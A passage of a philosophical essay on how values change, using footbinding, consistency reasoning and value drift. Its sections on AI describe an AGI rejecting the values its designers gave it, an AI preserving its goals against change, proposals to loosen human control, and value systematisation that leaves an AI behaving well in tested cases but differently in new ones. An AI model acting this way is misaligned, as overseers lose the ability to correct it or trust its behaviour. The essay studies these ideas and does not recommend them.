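One could reply that people also value getting things right. If the mother wanted above all to do what was really best for her daughter, an adviser aligned with that wish could have told her to stop. But almost everyone wants to do what is best, and such a general wish can't guide an adviser until someone specifies what is best. In 1850 the mother thought it was best to bind her daughter's feet. The reply succeeds only if her other values already favored a different answer, and we have to look at how footbinding ended to find out whether they did.

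### How footbinding ended

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah discusses footbinding in *The Honor Code* (2010). For centuries, Chinese families wrapped young girls' feet so tightly that the toes folded under and the arch bent. Small feet showed that a family was respectable and helped a daughter marry well. Critics had long pointed out the pain, and the government banned the practice in the 1660s but soon gave up the ban. Footbinding later ended within a generation. According to the political scientist Gerry Mackie, the share of girls with bound feet in Dingxian, a rural area south of Beijing, fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and to zero in 1919.

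Appiah thinks moral arguments can't explain this timing, because people had known them for so long. He makes the same point about duelling in Britain and the Atlantic slave trade. In his view, people's sense of honour changed. Educated Chinese had seen their country as the centre of civilisation and hadn't worried about what outsiders thought of it. After foreign powers defeated China in the nineteenth century, educated Chinese began to see it as one nation among many. The custom had once earned a family respect, but it now brought contempt on the whole country. In 1898 the reformer Kang Youwei told the emperor that foreigners ridiculed China for it.

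The reformers relied partly on values that parents already held. Parents cared about their daughters' pain, and Confucians taught that children should protect the bodies their parents had given them. But parents also wanted their daughters to marry, and a girl with natural feet might not find a husband. Reformers founded societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. This removed the conflict without changing anyone's values, just as lentils would at Anna's family lunch. An adviser aligned with the parents' values could have suggested such a society.

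The change in honour is harder to describe as people applying values they already had. People had always cared about honour, but few had thought theirs depended on the opinion of foreigners. Once they believed this, honour required the opposite of what it had before. Footbinding therefore gives Tubert and Tiehen partial support, because a standard did change, but parents already cared about much of what moved them.

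Honour may also have mattered less than Appiah supposes. The anthropologists Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates interviewed elderly women in many Chinese villages and argued in 2017 that footbinding kept girls sitting still at handwork such as spinning. This work lost its value when factories began to make cheap cloth. If Bossen and Gates are right, many parents stopped binding their daughters' feet because it was no longer profitable, and their moral views may have changed afterwards.

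### Whether exposing inconsistency changes standards

Even when a standard changes, people may reach the new one by noticing that their old judgements are inconsistent. In 2012 the philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar called this *moral consistency reasoning*. Someone reacts differently to two cases, looks for a morally relevant difference between them, and, if she finds none, changes one of her reactions.

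Suppose Anna's brother thinks it is wrong to keep a dog in a cage too small for it to turn round in, but buys pork from pigs kept in the same way. When Anna asks him what the difference is, he says that pigs taste better, but admits that it would still be wrong to cage a dog that way if dogs tasted as good. He now has a reason to object to the pigs' cages too. He only has to treat like cases alike to see this, whereas someone seeking reflective equilibrium would also need a general principle.

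There is evidence that people react to moral situations in two ways, one fast and emotional and the other slower and more deliberate, and that the two often conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* presents an optimistic response, which is that consistency reasoning may be well suited to resolving these conflicts.

If moral revolutions happen this way, reformers start them by showing people that they are misaligned with themselves. The brother's new view of pigs comes from his old view of dogs, so living by old values and adopting new ones are less distinct than Tubert and Tiehen's argument suggests.

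They have a good answer, however. Anna's brother could also become consistent by no longer minding about caged dogs, so his wish to be consistent doesn't settle which judgement he should change. If he chooses the change that helps the pigs, he does so for some other reason.

Kumar and May, in *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress*, argue that consistency reasoning has helped to change attitudes to gay rights, meat and charity, particularly when people reason with others in their social networks. A 2020 experiment by Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer supports part of this. They assigned 1,332 university students to a lesson on either the ethics of eating meat or charitable giving, and collected campus food receipts for 495 of them. The proportion of larger purchases that included meat fell from 52% to 45% after the meat lesson and stayed at 52% in the other group. The experiment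 shows that a lesson can change what people eat, but it doesn't show whether consistency reasoning caused the change.

People also react differently to moral cases depending on the order they meet them in, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this is true even of professional philosophers. Anna's brother might extend his concern for dogs to pigs if the conversation began with dogs, but dismiss concern for both animals if it began with bacon.

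*Future value change* (Hopster, 2022) gives examples of values that have appeared or faded. The table compares three of them with views on same-sex relationships. The middle column gives a way people could have reached the new view from an old one, but this doesn't prove that they reached it that way.

| Change | A possible route from older values | Which account fits better |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of same-sex relationships | People already admired love and loyalty in other couples | Consistency reasoning |
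| End of the stigma on children born outside marriage in England | People didn't blame children for other things their parents did | Consistency reasoning |
| Decline of chastity as a value in Western countries since the 1960s | People objected that society demanded it of women more than of men | A new standard, since they could have demanded it equally of both |
| Rise of sustainability as a value in the late twentieth century | People already cared about their grandchildren | Mostly a new standard |

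Hopster doubts that sustainability reduces to any of the goods philosophers usually list, such as pleasure, health and friendship. Concern for grandchildren explains part of why people value sustainability, but not why they want to preserve a forest that nobody's grandchildren will visit.

A change of standard also makes it harder to say that things have improved, because the new conduct looks worse by the old standard and any successful revolution looks like progress by the new one. *Moral Enhancement and the Human Condition* (2018) argues along similar lines against moral enhancement. All judgements of human excellence, it claims, rest on the human form of life, so radically changing that form of life would remove the basis for calling the result an improvement. This is a serious worry about remaking human beings, but it has less force against a reform like the end of footbinding, because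 people before and after the change agreed that a child's pain was bad.

Some AI researchers hope that alignment can produce moral progress. *ProgressGym* (Yang, 2024) provides 18 language models and texts covering nine centuries. Researchers can use them to test whether an AI can follow changing values, predict the next changes, and handle its own influence on the people it learns from. The models let researchers check predictions against what happened next. But values have also changed for the worse, so an AI that has learned how they are changing still needs a way to tell improvement from decline. If it judged by today's values, it would face Tubert and Tiehen's problem again.

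### The freedom to reject given values

In "Existentialist Risk and Value Misalignment" (2024), Tubert and Tiehen extend the argument to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches or exceeds human ability in all or many intellectual domains. They argue that two aims of AI research, building AGI and guaranteeing that it shares human values, are in tension.

Their argument depends on existential choices. Jean-Paul Sartre gave the example of a student in occupied France who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother, who lived only for him. None of the student's principles settled the question. By choosing, he would partly decide what would matter to him.

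Tubert and Tiehen count the ability to make such choices as part of human intelligence, so they think a human-like AGI would have it too and could come to reject the values its designers gave it. They call this danger *existentialist risk*, because the AI would take an active part in forming its own values. Their reason is that people reason about ends as well as means. Someone who could work out how to get anything she wanted, but could never question what her upbringing taught her to want, would lack a capacity that ordinary people have.

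In *Existentialist Risk*, the podcast host Blackman sums up their position as "aligning AGI is impossible". The paper's weaker conclusion is that a human-like capacity for changing values is in tension with a *guarantee* of alignment. Parents can't guarantee that their children will keep the values they were brought up with, but many children do.

The most serious difficulty is that choosing one's values may not be an intellectual ability. Many AI researchers accept the *orthogonality thesis*, which says that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. On this view, intelligence is skill in achieving goals. A system could outdo everyone at science, write a convincing novel about a religious conversion, and predict which readers would convert, without being able to change its own aims. It would usually also have a reason to keep them. For example, an AI that aimed to protect patients would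 expect to protect fewer if it gave up that aim.

Müller and Michael Cannon pointed out in 2021 that this thesis relies on a narrow notion of intelligence as skill at reaching goals, while the claim that AI might become superintelligent and escape human control relies on a general one. They concluded that the two claims can't be combined in one argument. Tubert and Tiehen could reply that their paper is about general intelligence. But a company could build a system with only the narrow kind that does every intellectual job anyone would pay for, and call it AGI. So Tubert and Tiehen's argument applies to AI designed to have a mind like ours, and it is less clear that very capable AI has to be like that.

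Others reach similar conclusions without existentialism. *Bounded Alignment* (2025) argues that general intelligence requires autonomy, self-motivation and lifelong learning, which rule out perfect alignment. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the orthogonality thesis for real-world intelligence because of the *frame problem*, the difficulty of working out which of countless facts matter to a decision. In *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, Mossakowski and Grass (2026) suggest treating a developing AGI somewhat like a child and gradually reducing human control over it.

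An AI's freedom to reject the values it was given might be welcome, but it could reject good values as well as bad ones. According to *Against Coercion* (2026), if moral truths are objective and an AI can discover them, it will depart from its designers' values only where those values are mistaken. Such an AI in 1850 might have objected to footbinding, but its designers would have had no obvious way to tell it from an AI that had gone wrong.

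### Consistent fanatics and sadists

Philosophers who hope that people will improve by thinking longer sometimes imagine a *long reflection*, a period in which humanity works out its values before making irreversible decisions. In *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, David Althaus doubts that this would help everyone. He worries mainly about malevolent traits, such as sadism and psychopathy, and about fanatical ideologies.

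Fanatical ideologies typically forbid criticism and treat doubt as a kind of evil, which gives their followers a reason not to reflect. Some malevolent people would get rid of their cruel urges if they could, but others endorse them and see empathy as weakness. Frankfurt would call a person who endorses his cruelty wholehearted. His desires, second-order desires and conduct all agree, so an adviser looking for self-misalignment would find nothing to correct.

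Althaus also distinguishes people who are indifferent to suffering from those who want it. A selfish factory owner might accept payment to use a slightly less efficient method that causes less pain. A sadist is much harder to bargain with, because the pain is what he wants. Althaus notes that fanatics often believe "wrongdoers" deserve extreme suffering, and may count nearly everyone who disagrees with them as a wrongdoer. More powerful technology would let such people carry out these wishes more fully, and an AI aligned with one of them would help.

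Appealing to consistency often works against cruelty, because a cruel person usually objects to being treated the same way. In 1963, R. M. Hare showed the limit of this argument by imagining a Nazi who sincerely accepts that he too should die if he turns out to be Jewish. This fanatic passes the test of treating like cases alike. Hare thought such people were rare, and he may have been right, since most people who support a cruel rule want exceptions to it.

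Those exceptions can save lives. In his 1943 speech to SS generals, Himmler also complained that every German had one "decent Jew" whom he wanted to spare. Someone who supported the persecution but hid a Jewish neighbour was inconsistent. Making him consistent could have meant persuading him to abandon the ideology or to hand over his neighbour, which is what Himmler wanted. Huckleberry Finn made the same kind of exception when he didn't turn Jim in.

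### Small steps that the first self would reject

A person with decent values can also end up with terrible ones, even if she endorses every step. Stuart Armstrong described how this might happen to him in a 2013 post called "Mahatma Armstrong: CEVed to death". The title refers to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky's proposal for what an AI should follow.

Armstrong begins by wanting to be more altruistic. The second Armstrong values all humans equally and starts to care more about animals. The third sees no good reason to put humans above other animals, so he values all sentient creatures equally. Sentience has no clear boundary, so the fourth values all living things. Life has no clear boundary either, given cases like viruses, so the fifth includes art, beauty and anything else worthwhile. Almost anything might be beautiful to someone, so the sixth values everything. The seventh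 notices that living things keep destroying one another and damaging valuable rocks. He decides to destroy all life and preserve what is left in a world where nothing changes.

In several of these steps, Armstrong tries to make his values more consistent by removing a boundary he can't justify. He could have questioned the step instead, for example by saying that a rock has no experiences and a dog does, and that this difference matters even if some cases lie in between, just as some people are bald even though baldness has no sharp cutoff. So the story is partly a warning about bad reasoning. But each Armstrong finds his reasoning good at the time, and he has no better judge to consult than himself.

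Gradual change also adds up. Suppose each change removes 10% of Anna's remaining original values, and no lost value returns. She keeps about 48% of her original values after seven changes and about 12% after 20. Each version would still recognise the next as nearly herself, so going slowly protects Anna only if someone also compares the latest version with the first.

Armstrong claimed that such drift was possible, not that it was inevitable. He wanted his initial values to prevail if they conflicted badly with the later ones. He also denied that the seventh Armstrong's values deserve respect just because they grew out of his own, since torture might make him accept any values at all.

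His rule can also block improvements. A mother in 1850 might have been appalled by a great-granddaughter who ran about on unbound feet, went to university and chose her own husband. If the mother's initial values had prevailed, none of this would have happened. If an earlier self would be horrified, that is a good reason to stop and look for a mistake, but there may not be one.

### Many values recast as a few

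In 2023, the AI researcher Richard Ngo described another way to lose values, which he called *value systematisation*. It happens when someone comes to see her earlier values as examples or special cases of simpler, broader ones. Ngo compared it to scientists explaining many observations with one theory. His best-known human example is utilitarianism, which recasts honesty, loyalty, kindness and everything else people care about as ways of increasing well-being.

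Suppose Anna decides that all her values come down to reducing suffering. Like Mill, she could then settle Sunday's conflict by comparing amounts.

| What Anna values now | How she would recast it | What she could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday lunch with her family | It makes several people happier | Her reason to prefer this family to any other lonely people |
| Telling her grandmother the truth | Lies hurt people who discover them | Her reason to be honest when nobody would find out |
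| The lives of animals | Farming causes pain | Her objection to killing an animal painlessly |

Anna might decide that some of these losses are corrections. Perhaps she only ever cared about animals' pain, and talking about their lives was a vague way of saying so. Scientists also sometimes throw out an observation when a good theory explains everything else. But an observation that doesn't fit can also show that the theory is wrong. If Anna still feels that she has deceived her grandmother after explaining why no harm was done, the simpler theory has probably left something out.

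Ngo is mainly concerned with AI. Training might give a system many separate values that look acceptable to its designers, such as being honest, obeying instructions and avoiding harm. If the system later came to treat these as special cases of a broader goal, it might still behave as before in situations its designers had tested but act very differently in new ones. In that case it would have become more coherent but less aligned. It is uncertain how strongly any mind is drawn to simplify its values, and many people have a long list of values without feeling any need to shorten it.

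### When to leave an inconsistency alone

A person doesn't need to keep all her inconsistencies just because some are useful. The smoker is unlikely to lose anything of value by giving up cigarettes. But a person, or an adviser helping her, should be slower to remove an inconsistency if any of the following is true.

**The value she endorses is doubtful.** Huck and the mother in 1850 had both absorbed a value from people who had reason to want them to hold it, and neither had heard the case against it from anyone they respected. It is also a bad sign if most of the harm from acting on a value falls on other people who have no say in it, as it did on Jim and the daughter. A value's origin alone can't settle whether to doubt it. Dale and Saad examine arguments that cast doubt on values by pointing to how they evolved, but evolution probably helped to shape Anna's attachment to her family as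 well as her appetite for lamb. If she doubted every value that evolution helped to explain, she would doubt nearly all of them.

**The motive that resists a person's judgement may be a response to something she missed.** The mother's reluctance was a response to her daughter's pain. Anna can check for this by asking whether her feeling changes when the facts do. If she gives in only when her grandmother looks hurt, and never when an uncle is serving, the feeling may be a response to something about her grandmother. If she gives in whenever the lamb smells good, it is a response to the smell. The check can fail, since prejudice can also respond reliably to facts about people. James, the judge, feels his bias only when the defendant is African-American, but he has already considered race and concluded that it shouldn't affect a sentence.

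**She couldn't undo the change.** An if-then plan is easy to drop. A drug that permanently changed what Anna cared about would be much riskier, because moral dispositions are fragile and she might see nothing wrong afterward. A trial period helps only if she can still judge the result by her earlier values when it ends. Armstrong's story suggests setting the date of that judgment in advance and comparing her values then with her original ones, rather than with those of a month earlier.

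The table applies these tests to people already described.

| Inconsistency | Is the endorsed value doubtful? | Does the resisting motive track something missed? | Is the change hard to undo? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The smoker keeps buying cigarettes | No | Probably not | Not with nicotine patches |
| James gives biased sentences | No | No | Probably not, if the drug wears off |
| Anna eats lamb because of the smell | Not obviously | No | Not with a plan |
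| Anna eats lamb because her grandmother looks hurt | Not obviously | Possibly | Not with a plan |
| The mother loosens the bandages | Yes | Yes | Yes, because tight binding deforms the foot |

Leaving an inconsistency alone can do harm too, and the harm may fall on someone else. James goes on sentencing people while he thinks about whether to take the drug, so he should act quickly or let another judge hear the cases. When Anna isn't sure why she gives in, she has more time than James, but there will be lamb on the table again in a fortnight, and she could ring her grandmother before then.
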